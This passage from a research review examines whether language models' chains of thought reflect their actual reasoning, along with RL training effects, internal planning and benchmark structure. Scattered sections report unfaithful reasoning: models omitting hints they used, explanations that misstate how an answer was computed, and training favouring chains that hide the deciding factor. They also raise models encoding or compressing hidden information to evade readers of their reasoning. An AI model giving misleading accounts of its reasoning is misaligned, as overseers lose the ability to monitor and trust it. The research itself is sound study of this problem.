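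DeepSeek-R1-Zero is different, because its chains grew from short to very long as its scores rose. Wen and colleagues' theorem may explain this growth. If long chains are right more often than short ones, they get a positive weight on average, whatever they contain. The same effect produces overthinking on easy questions. Separating the two effects in a model like this would require a comparison at equal chain length, because total scores combine them.

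### More problems and more attempts

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change their result. NVIDIA's team trained a model on 136,000 problems of five kinds, using about 16,000 hours of processor time. To keep the model exploring, they applied a small penalty for moving away from a reference model and replaced the reference whenever progress stalled. Pass@1 rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

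The jump on puzzles is hard to explain as refinement of an existing ability, but pass@1 alone can't establish that training added a new one. *ProRL* (2025), the best-known study of prolonged training, presents such training as expanding what models can solve. According to Wen and colleagues, the study found new patterns of reasoning but also reported a loss on pass@k. They cite another 2025 study in which the trained model stayed ahead at up to 1,024 attempts, particularly on recent programming problems.

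The ProRL model stopped improving after about 3,000 training updates with 16 attempts per question, and then got worse. Liu and colleagues got it improving again by raising the number of attempts to 512 per question.

Their explanation is that probabilities must sum to 1, so an update that makes the correct chains in a sample more likely must make other chains less likely, and these may include correct chains that the sample missed. A chain with a probability of 1 per cent is missing from 85 per cent of samples of 16, but from only 0.6 per cent of samples of 512. In a simulation with 10,000 correct options among 128,000, small samples made some correct options less likely, while very large samples made every correct option more likely. The simulation greatly simplifies the problem by treating a whole solution as one choice. Still, Yue and colleagues had seen a hint of the same effect when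 pass@128 improved slightly after they raised the number of attempts from 8 to 32.

Much of the narrowing probably comes from how people train the models. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems instead of averages. During training, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while others stopped being solvable, and the losses increasingly offset the gains. When the researchers restricted updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

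Chance would produce some of this movement without any training. If a model's success rate on a problem is 1 in 256, it fails all 256 attempts 37 per cent of the time, and has a 63 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in another 256. Chance can't easily explain a higher total of solved problems, however, so the restricted run is stronger evidence of expansion than the individual problems that went from unsolved to solved.

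*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) gives a similar account of why there is evidence for both views. Training leaves the model's internal features almost unchanged, so performance improves most on easy problems. Learning hard problems extends what the model can solve, but the model forgets some easy ones in the process. Pass@k can rise when the model forgets little, as happens on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

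### Crossing between clusters of easy steps

If training only changes the odds of steps that the base model could already take, can the result still count as a new ability? Kim, Wu and colleagues (2025) study this question in *Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a simplified model of knowledge space.

Each state is a single assertion, and the states form $K$ clusters of up to about $M$ states each. Steps within a cluster are easy, such as rearranging an equation. A few hard steps, such as applying the right theorem, lead from one cluster to another, and the base model takes each with a small probability of order $\varepsilon$. In the domino problem, trying another arrangement stays within a cluster, while thinking about the colours of the squares moves to a new one.

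A chain wanders around its cluster and spends only about $1/M$ of its steps at an exit. It then leaves with a probability of about $\varepsilon$, so one crossing takes about $M/\varepsilon$ steps. A hard problem needs a number of crossings proportional to $K$. Apart from logarithmic factors, the expected time to reach the answer is therefore

$$\frac{KM}{\varepsilon}$$

With 5 clusters of 100 states and $\varepsilon$ equal to one in a million, this is 500 million steps. Making the crossings 100 times as likely cuts it to 5 million.

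Kim and colleagues find the crossings by search. From a random state, they run several chains in parallel, long enough to visit the whole surrounding cluster. They then keep running the chains until each one leaves the cluster, and record the steps that took them out. Repeating this from enough starting points finds every crossing with high probability.

Reinforcement learning then rewards the recorded steps, which raises $\varepsilon$ to a ceiling set by the size of the clusters. The search takes about as long as solving one problem before training. This time is amortised over later problems, each of which the model solves faster by the full factor. The model's overall behaviour hardly changes, because crossings between clusters remain a tiny share of its steps.

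Favouring all unlikely steps would not work, because some of them stay within a cluster and look the same locally as the steps that cross to another. Kim and colleagues prove that a learner must explore beyond the neighbourhood of its own chain to efficiently solve a related task that depends on knowing which steps were crossings.

The model simplifies a good deal by assuming that every step is valid, that the base model has learned the steps' probabilities almost perfectly, and that the reward is for leaving a cluster rather than for a correct answer. Training adds no new steps, so in one sense it never creates an ability.

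### When better odds amount to a new skill

In practice, better odds can amount to a new ability. Suppose that a problem needs five hard steps, and that the base model takes each one when needed with a probability of 0.02. It completes all five about once in 312 million attempts, too rarely for any pass@k test to detect. If training raises each probability to 0.5, the model succeeds about once in 32 attempts, and its pass@256 is over 99.9 per cent. The base model could already take every step, but a user would find that only the trained model can solve the problem.

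The model could not have learned this from the five-step problem, because it would never have produced a success to reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about hard problems in general, and concludes that some outside structure must come first. Problems that need only one of the hard steps could provide that structure. If each attempt at such a problem succeeds with probability 0.02, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success 28 per cent of the time, so the model could learn each step separately and then use all five together.

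That last part is an assumption, since a model may know two skills and still fail to combine them. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) cites *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, whose title claims that language models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones. A convincing test would use skills that the base model performs reliably one at a time but never combines, even in thousands of attempts.

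Hu and colleagues' experiment comes close to such a test, because training on sums with at most four numbers also improved accuracy on sums with five. But the untrained model already solved some of the longer sums, so its chance of combining the steps was not negligible even before training.

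## Tests of whether written chains of thought carry out the search

People often illustrate the search view of reasoning with the text that a reasoning model writes before it answers. The model writes out an approach, points out a problem with it, then goes back and tries another, so the text looks like a search through knowledge space. The text could be the search itself, a partial record of a search inside the network, or something that contributes nothing to the answer. Researchers test these possibilities by changing the text, either in training or at run time, and checking whether the answers change.

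### Validity, causal role and faithfulness

The tests measure three properties that are easy to confuse:

- A step is valid if it follows from what came before, as the baker's 40 − 4 = 36 does.
- A step is causal if the answer depends on it. Suppose someone changes the 36 in the text to 30. If the model then answers £15 instead of £18, the step was causal.
- A chain is faithful if it reports what produced the answer. A model that remembered £18 from its training text could still write out a perfect derivation, which would be valid but not faithful.

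Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated that the sum was near 92, while another worked out from the 6 and the 9 that it ended in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. That method is valid, but the explanation is unfaithful because the model did not compute the sum that way. The explanation also came after the answer, so it could not have caused the answer.

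A chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it, but it can also leave out a cause of that answer. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, review experiments in which researchers added a hint to the question. In many of the settings tested, reasoning models that used the hint mentioned it less than 20 per cent of the time, though they mentioned it much more often in others.

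### Backtracking and checking in DeepSeek-R1's text

Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, used another language model to label the stages in 400 of DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought, then checked the labels by hand. DeepSeek-R1 usually restates the problem, breaks it into parts and reaches a first answer. It then reconsiders that answer, often several times, before committing to a final one. In some of these later rounds it tries a new approach, in some it drops an approach almost at once, and in many it repeats a check it has already made.

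One problem asks how many ways eight people can sit round a table if three of them want to sit together. DeepSeek-R1 treated the three as a block and got 720, which is right. It then fixed one person's seat and got 240, compared the two methods repeatedly, and by its twentieth round had also reached 480. This has the form of a search, since it compares alternatives. But the model behaved similarly on a question about a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white. After finding the answer, 3, it kept returning to what "half that much" referred to.

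Marjanović and colleagues doubt that this constant rechecking reflects real monitoring of progress. They also warn that DeepSeek filtered and edited some of the training text, so people may have selected for the patterns. That warning applies less to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which came to check its work more often without such examples. For either model, reading the chains of thought can't show whether the answer depends on them.

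### Models trained on the wrong search

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether the content of a chain of thought matters. They trained small transformers, with about 380 million parameters, to find paths through 30×30 mazes. Like Searchformer, the models learned to write a record of an A\* search and then the path. A program could check every step of the record against the maze.

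For comparison, the researchers trained other models on search records swapped between mazes, so each training example contained a maze, a search of an unrelated maze, and the correct path through the first maze. The table shows how often each model found a legal path to the goal.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Path only | Correct records | Swapped records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Same kind | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
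| Without loops | Caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls | Same kind | – | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Randomly placed walls | Caves | – | 62.1% | 95.4% |

Models that wrote records of searching a different maze did as well as the others or much better, even though such a record can't be the search that found the path. Writing a record still helped a great deal, since a model trained on paths alone solved only a tenth of the mazes. The extra tokens may have given the network more room to compute, or learning to write the records may have taught it something useful about mazes. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

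As the researchers swapped a larger share of the records, performance first fell and then recovered. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. That makes sense if a model can learn to use the record or to work around it, but has trouble when the record is only sometimes relevant.

Reinforcement learning on final answers did not correct the errors in the written records. For the model trained on correct records of mazes with random walls, it raised accuracy from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, while the share of correct answers with a fully valid record fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent.

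Valmeekam and colleagues also argue that a valid record poorly predicts a correct answer, even in models trained on correct records. This argument is less convincing, because on mazes without loops 97.7 per cent of the correct answers came with a valid record, and one wrong step in a record thousands of tokens long was enough to fail the check. Their results with swapped records are much stronger evidence. They show that a network can learn to solve a search problem while writing irrelevant text, but not that large language models usually do so.

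### Replacing the chain with dots

An even simpler replacement for a chain of thought is a row of dots. Commercial models in 2023 gained nothing from the dots, but Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that this was not a basic limit of transformers. They trained a 34-million-parameter model to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero, counting only the last digit of each sum. The model failed when it had to answer at once and scored 100 per cent when it could write dots first.

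The model learned to use the dots only if its training also included written solutions made of independent sums, which a network can compute in parallel. Solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones did not teach it to use the dots. The theory of serial computation explains why: each dot gives the network another place to compute in parallel, but it carries no result from the last layer back to the first, so dots can't increase the number of sequential operations. To track five cups through a long list of rearrangements, a model needs to write down something that changes with each result.

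By 2026, large models could use dots without special training. Brauer and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3 on small systems of equations in which each value depends on the one before. Its accuracy rose from 31 per cent when it answered at once to 61 per cent when dots separated the question from the answer. The accuracy of Kimi K2, another large open model, rose from 18 to 36 per cent.

The researchers could also read some of this hidden work. On questions such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, the first number appeared in the network's activity over the early dots, the second over later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When the answer was wrong, both numbers were usually present but the sum was missing. To test whether this activity affected the answer, the researchers copied it from the dots of one system of equations to those of another. The answer changed in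 35 per cent of cases, and in 6 per cent it became the answer to the system the activity was copied from. Most of the changes were therefore errors rather than transferred answers, but they show that the answer clearly depended on the activity over the dots.

They then compared dots with written working on the same equations. With dots, the intermediate values appeared across the layers in the same order as when the model answered immediately, but spread over more positions. With written working, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. On these problems, the model therefore seems to calculate each step as it writes it, and the process with dots is different.

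### Which steps affect the answer

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured the effect of single steps in open reasoning models. They made small random changes to the numbers in a step, stopped the chain there and asked for the answer. They did this twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed as well. The score of a step $s$ is

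$$\tfrac12\Big(\big|P_1(s)-P_1(s')\big|+\big|P_0(s)-P_0(s')\big|\Big)$$

Here $s'$ is the altered step, and $P$ is the probability the model assigns to the answer it reached with its full chain. The subscript is 1 when the earlier steps are intact and 0 when they are altered.

The second half matters because a step can be useful without being indispensable. Suppose a check repeats an earlier calculation. Altering the check might lower the probability only from 0.98 to 0.97 if the original calculation is intact. If that calculation is wrong, an intact check might raise the probability from 0.10 to 0.60. The score averages the two differences, giving about 0.26, which counts as a large effect.

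On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60 per cent of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35 per cent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 per cent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Even self-checks sometimes had no effect. In some cases, the model answered from errors that the researchers had introduced earlier in the chain, although a correct check followed them. By adjusting the network's internal activity to make it use the check, the researchers recovered up to about 51 per cent of the right answers.

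A low score can have other explanations. An essential early step may score near zero because the model is still too far from the answer for any single step to make a difference. A dead end will also score low, because changing a number in an abandoned attempt rarely affects the answer, even though trying and rejecting paths is part of searching.

Removing steps addresses the first of these worries. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps, Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy, while deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. This doesn't settle whether the deleted steps helped to find the solution, since a record of dead ends is unnecessary once the solution has been found, even if exploring them helped to find it.

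Retraining gives stronger evidence on whether the written chain carries out the search. A smaller Nemotron model trained on 300 shortened chains still solved 88 per cent of new MATH problems, while its average output length fell by a third, from 732 tokens to 488 (the paper incorrectly calls this a 66 per cent reduction). At least some of the text was therefore unnecessary, even for finding answers.

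### How a partial chain changes the chance of success

In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cut a chain off at some point, let the model finish it 128 times and counted how often it got the right answer. They call this the chain's "potential". It is $S(K)$ from the theory of reward training, the chance of success from the current knowledge state.

If written reasoning works like a search, the chance of success should jump when the model finds a hard step and drop when it enters a dead end. Both patterns appeared on the 2024 AIME. Across six models, between 36 and 62 per cent of the correct chains contained a sharp rise, and between 5 and 41 per cent contained a sharp drop. In one chain, the chance of success fell when the model tried an inequality that looked promising but didn't fit the problem, and rose again when the model noticed that two of the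 unknowns had to be equal. Such jumps resemble the rare crossings between clusters in Kim and colleagues' model.

Other jumps made less sense. One model got through the hard part of a problem with little change in its chances of reaching the correct answer, then struggled to substitute a number into an equation it already had. In some chains, the chances stayed near zero until the very end, usually because the model was guessing. This happened in 20 per cent of the correct chains from the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested and in none from Qwen3-32B.

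Text in a flat stretch may still be useful. As Bachmann and colleagues point out, a long multiplication may be easy for the model but still necessary. Their measure shows where a chain overcomes a difficulty, and Zhao and colleagues' alterations show whether the answer depends on particular numbers.

Their last experiment is the best evidence here that content matters. They gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, the opening part of a chain written by a stronger one. As little as 20 per cent of the chain noticeably improved the small model's accuracy on the 2025 AIME, even when the chain came from GPT-OSS-20B, which belongs to a different model family and writes in a different style. The small model had no chance to learn a private use for this text, as the maze models could with their swapped records, so it must have used something in the text that both models could interpret.

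### Why training can leave unused text in place

The essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* explains why reinforcement learning can keep steps that do nothing, comparing them to vestigial organs, which remain after they have lost their function. Because the policy gradient gives every token in an attempt the same weight, training makes text more likely if it tends to appear in successful attempts, whether or not it caused the success. Text that appears equally often in right and wrong attempts gets a weight of about zero on average, so training doesn't remove it. Text that once helped can also survive after the network has learned to reach the answer directly.

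The essay's main example is a model trained to approve or reject loan applications, with a reward that follows a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians. The model followed its rule 99.5 per cent of the time, but its written reasoning was often about other things. Andy Arditi, one of the researchers behind the original loan experiment, then made the model answer without writing any reasoning. It still followed the rule in 73.6 per cent of cases with the original instructions, and in 81.3 per cent when the instructions no longer asked for reasoning.

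The essay attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. That may be right, but the drop is large. If guessing would score 50 per cent, the model lost between 37 and 52 per cent of its advantage over guessing, so the text may have carried out some of the search.

The same mechanism can make a chain unfaithful even without pressure to hide anything. In another version, the rule was to approve only applicants with a negative net income. A model that discusses income will usually favour applicants with higher incomes, which earns less reward under this rule. Chains that ignored income or played it down therefore earned more reward, and training reinforced them.

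A commenter objects that a length penalty would probably remove most unused text. This fits Hanna and Corrado's theorem, in which every thought is penalised. The essay accepts the point but warns that a length penalty might also push models to pack hidden information into fewer words. The penalty would probably leave no reasoning at all on a task as easy as the loan rule.

### Tasks where the model needs the text

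Much of the disagreement between these experiments could come from differences in how hard the problems are. The loan rule is simple enough for a network to apply in one pass. When a problem needs more consecutive operations than one pass allows, the model has to write out some of the intermediate results. The four-digit sums in Hanna and Corrado's experiment may be one example, since models rarely solved them without the partial sums.

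Brauer and colleagues cite a study which argues that when models need a chain of thought to do a task, they struggle to hide their intentions from someone reading it unless they get substantial help. But even a chain that the model needs could be unreadable, because the model could in principle store its results in a code. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) quotes William Merrill, who worked on the experiments with dots, as saying that nothing guarantees a meaningful chain.

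It is hard to know how far these results apply to the strongest models. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw chains of thought, so outsiders mostly test open models. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that a well-known failure of earlier reasoning models came from a quirk of their training and no longer occurs. His reply is about whether the models get the right answers, not whether their text explains how they reach them.

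### Planning inside the network

A misleading chain doesn't show that the model did no search. The Sokoban networks planned without writing anything, and the model that solved mazes after writing about the wrong ones must have found its paths some other way. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, are among the strongest critics of reading chains as thought, but they too describe training as gradually building a verifier's signal into what the model generates, which is close to amortisation. They reject the idea that the text has to describe how the model reached its answer.

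Researchers have to look inside the network to find a hidden search. When Lindsey and colleagues gave a model the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", they found activity representing Texas between the prompt and the answer, "Austin". When they replaced it with activity representing California, the model answered "Sacramento". The network had taken two inference steps within one forward pass, though it also used a more direct association between Dallas and Austin.

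They also found planning in rhyming poems. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" changed both the ending and the words leading up to it. When the researchers inserted a different target word in 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. But they found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

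Finding a future word in a network's activity is not enough to show planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could predict the model's later outputs even though the model does no planning. They therefore count an internal representation as planning only if it causes the future word and also shapes the words before it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) sets a similar causal test, and *Where's the Plan?* (2026) separates places where a probe can find a plan from places where the model uses one.

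By this standard, Hanna and Ameisen found simple planning in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. In a sentence about someone who handles financial records, the 14-billion-parameter model represented "accountant" early enough to write "an" instead of "a" before it. Models with 8 billion parameters or fewer did this much less reliably. When the larger models wrote rhyming couplets, changing the planned sound often changed the rhyme, but the words before the new rhyme did not lead up to it any better than the original words had.

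How far ahead a model plans also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on artificial grammars mostly prepared the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths held information about much later steps.

Hanna and Ameisen hypothesise that reinforcement learning may encourage longer plans, but they did not test this. They suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning because the training text always supplies the correct next word, even after the model has predicted a bad one. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

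None of these studies shows a language model building several chains of inference internally and dropping the ones that fail, as the Sokoban networks do with routes. The model in the Dallas example does follow a chain of inference, but only a short one. In the rhyme example, the model considers alternative words rather than alternative lines of argument.

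## Comparisons across models: is reasoning a distinct capability

Developers sell "reasoning models", and leaderboards often list tests of reasoning separately from tests of knowledge. Both practices suggest that reasoning is a distinct ability, which one model can have more of than another. The search definition leaves this open, because every model might search for chains of steps but do it well only in subjects it has practised.

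### What "distinct" could mean

People who call reasoning distinct may be making any of three claims, and one can hold without the others:

- Separate mechanism: a model reasons by a different process from the one it uses to recall facts.
- Independent variation: one model can know more than another and still reason worse.
- Transfer: a model that learns to reason in one field can use the skill in another.

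Defining reasoning as search gives little support to the idea that it is a separate mechanism. The definition counts recalling a fact as one kind of inference step, so recall and deduction are part of the same search. It does separate the steps a model can take from the policy that chooses among them, but a single network can hold both.

Under the definition, knowledge and reasoning can vary independently, though this is easy to miss. Suppose that a question requires a model to know two facts and choose four steps correctly. Model A knows each fact with probability 0.9 and chooses each step correctly with probability 0.7, so it succeeds $0.9^2\times0.7^4$ of the time, or 19 per cent. Model B has probabilities of 0.6 and 0.95 and succeeds 29 per cent of the time, although it would do much worse than A on a test of facts alone. If the next generation of models has 0.95 for both, it will do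 better than A and B on both the question and the test of facts. Scores for knowledge and reasoning would then rise together across generations, even though the two quantities are separate.

The definition suggests that reasoning should transfer partially between subjects. Habits such as checking a result or splitting a problem into parts are useful almost everywhere, while others, such as spotting which theorem to apply, are useful in one subject.

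### Turning reasoning off in the same model

Models differ in many ways at once, so it helps to compare a model with itself. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) forced three open reasoning models to leave their thinking section empty, then let them think as usual. They tested the models on factual questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which the models had to answer from memory, and on competition problems from MATH.

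| Model | Thinking | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Off | 45.2% | 24.6% | 25.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | On | 60.1% | 30.7% | 80.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Off | 41.4% | 23.1% | 71.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | On | 55.1% | 28.0% | 85.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Off | 11.8% | 6.8% | 65.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | On | 12.7% | 7.4% | 64.9% |

The evidence that reasoning is a distinct capability looks strong for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, but weaker for the other two models. Thinking removed about three-quarters of GPT-OSS-20B's errors on MATH but only about a quarter of its errors on TriviaQA. Olmo gained about 14 percentage points from thinking on both tests, and the smallest model gained almost nothing on either. Two of the three models did well on MATH even without thinking, possibly because a model with an empty thinking section can still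 write out its working in its answer.

Reasoning can also make models perform worse. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave models a text version of Raven's matrices, a test in which people work out the missing item in a pattern. When the models had eight answers to choose from, they did better with reasoning turned off. Haznitrama and colleagues think the wrong options misled the models during long chains of thought. When the models had to write their own answers, turning reasoning off made no consistent difference.

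These comparisons show that the extra steps matter more for some problems than others. They don't reveal a separate mechanism, because the same network produces the answer with or without them.

### Reasoning as a way to remember

The improvement on TriviaQA needs explaining because trivia questions usually don't require working anything out. In Ma and Hewitt's example, a model asked for Australia's capital might name Sydney and Melbourne, then recall purpose-built capitals, and so arrive at Canberra.

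*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) checked that this was recall. It used models that let users switch reasoning on and off, and questions that mostly asked for a single fact. Reasoning raised pass@k at every $k$ up to 100, and the gap often widened as $k$ grew. In one case, reasoning almost doubled the share of questions that the model could answer at all. Questions labelled as complex benefited no more than simple ones, although there were too few complex questions for a precise comparison.

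The researchers then tested two explanations on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one experiment, they replaced each chain of thought with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on one set of questions rose from 20.6 per cent without reasoning to 26.2 per cent with this filler, and on another from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent. Some of the benefit therefore comes from extra computation, as in the experiments with dots. But more than about 2,000 tokens of filler made the results worse, and no amount of it matched real reasoning.

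In the other experiment, the researchers took the facts the model had recalled while thinking, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the model this short list with reasoning switched off. The list alone recovered most of the gain in pass@k. So related facts make the answer easier to retrieve, much as thinking of a school can bring back a teacher's name. But chains of thought that contained a false fact were much more likely to end in a wrong answer.

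This is good evidence for the idea of searching a knowledge space. Each recalled fact changes the knowledge state, which changes what the model is likely to recall next, and some facts are hard to reach except through others. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) estimated how common such facts are. It counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when shown the start of the Wikipedia passage that contained it, and as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of them in reverse. For instance, a model might remember that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but not be able to say which famous band played its first gig there.

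GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the 2,150 facts, but without thinking they failed the stricter test on 25 to 33 per cent. Across the models, thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that were stored but not directly known. It helped most with obscure facts and reversed questions.

The same results make the line between knowing and reasoning hard to draw. Sydney does not imply Canberra, and no other step in that chain follows logically from the one before. Most people would call this remembering, but it counts as reasoning under the search definition. Quiz scores measure search as well as stored knowledge, so comparing "knowledge tests" with "reasoning tests" doesn't cleanly separate knowledge from reasoning.

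Reinforcement learning makes it even harder to separate reasoning from recall. In *Helping Language Models Reason to Remember the Knowledge They Already Have*, Ma and Hewitt of Columbia University trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA, with rewards for correct answers. Its score rose from 60.1 to 70.0 per cent, and it also improved by 4.2 points on Natural Questions. But its chains of thought grew only from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and they rarely contained better reasoning. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model considered Rabindranath Tagore and answered "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model wrote only the correct answer, "Rudyard Kipling".

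In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for correct factual answers given without any reasoning, then tested them on facts that did not appear in training. Qwen2.5-7B's score on Natural Questions rose from 21.4 to 34.1 per cent. With one or two attempts, the trained models often did as well as the originals did with 16 or 32, but at 256 attempts the gap had mostly closed. The original models could already produce the answers with low probability, and training amortised recall by making those answers likely on the first attempt.

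The models gained most from training on questions they had failed in all 128 attempts beforehand. These questions made up about 18 per cent of the data, but training on them alone produced about 83 per cent of the full gain. Correct answers to some of them still appeared occasionally during training, and rewarding those answers made them more common. Training hardly helped on SimpleQA, where the models initially answered about 4 or 5 per cent of questions correctly.

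### Does training in one field help in others?

If reasoning is a general skill, practice in mathematics should improve programming or science too. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, evaluated more than 20 reasoning models and found that many had improved in mathematics but not much elsewhere. The training method seemed to matter most. To test this, they trained two versions of Qwen3-14B on the same mathematics problems, one to imitate correct chains of thought from a larger model and the other with rewards for correct answers.

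| Test | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |

The two versions were almost equally good at mathematics, but imitation made the model worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. Reinforcement learning improved every score in the table, though scores on medical questions, which depend heavily on knowledge, rose only 2.6 points. Huan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changed the model's word probabilities much less than imitation did. It mainly affected connecting words such as "But" and "So", while imitation also affected many words unrelated to the task. This fits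 the theory that reward training reweights steps the model could already take. If many of those steps are general, such as raising an objection, they should be useful in other subjects.

Transfer is much less even in *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained the smaller Qwen3-4B on one of four fields and tested it on all four. The logic problems are about an island where some people always tell the truth and the rest always lie. The table gives gains in percentage points.

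| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on puzzles about liars and truth-tellers improved the model's performance in mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. The puzzles are unlikely to have taught it algebra. The researchers suggest that the base model had already seen a lot of mathematics, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring out the ability. Logic and puzzles were probably rarer in its training text, and the model needed direct practice to improve at them.

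The gain in the science column may reflect better-formatted answers rather than any improvement in science. GPQA is a multiple-choice test with four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent. The base model scored only about 10 per cent, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. After training on mathematics it scored 19.6 per cent, still worse than guessing. Huan and colleagues' larger model started well above the guessing level, which makes its improvement in science more convincing.

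The order of training mattered as well. A model trained only on science scored 38.3 per cent on GPQA. Training it on mathematics afterwards cut this to 25.4 per cent, but a model trained on mathematics first and science second scored 40.8 per cent. A single general skill should not depend so much on the order of training. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) reports the same uneven pattern in its own experiments, and proposes choosing what to train on next partly by how much each field helps the others.

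Together, the studies suggest that training with rewards in one field can strengthen a model's general habits and bring out abilities it already has in another, but is a poor substitute for practice in a field the model hardly knows.

### What benchmark scores have in common

Psychologists have long studied the structure of human intelligence by giving many people many tests. They use factor analysis to look for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain why some scores rise and fall together. If reasoning varies independently of knowledge across models, reasoning tests should share a factor that knowledge tests lack.

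An early study seemed to find that reasoning is a distinct capability. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors that together explained 82 per cent of the variation. They interpreted these as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting text). Training models to follow instructions was associated with higher reasoning scores and lower language modelling scores, which suggests that the two can vary separately.

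The factors only partly matched their names. Two tests of deduction were only weakly related to the reasoning factor, while a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions had one of the strongest relationships with it. The reasoning and comprehension factors were also correlated at 0.51. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the fit was poor, with only 29 models. All of these models predate the use of reinforcement learning to train long chains of thought.

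Later studies have mostly found one dominant factor. Haznitrama and colleagues found a single factor across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories and 0.79 within the same category. A model's score on one mathematics benchmark therefore predicts its score in an unrelated subject nearly as well as it predicts its score on another mathematics benchmark.

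Correlated scores don't mean that models have one general ability. Over the past century, cars have become faster, safer and better at braking, so these qualities would be highly correlated in a sample of cars from every decade, even though brakes and engines are different parts. Differences in size can produce similar correlations among language models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) argues that the dominant factor in such analyses often stands in for the number of parameters. Kearns's method accounts for size before looking for abilities, and it predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than an existing method based on size and past scores.

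Companies mostly no longer publish the sizes of their leading models, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used release dates instead. The data came from a public leaderboard in July 2026, where 96 model versions had scores on all twelve benchmarks. One factor accounted for 74.5 per cent of the benchmarks' shared variation, and a model's release date explained about half of the differences in that factor. Removing the effect of date reduced the factor's share to 59.6 per cent, although the uncertainty was so large that the true reduction could be zero.

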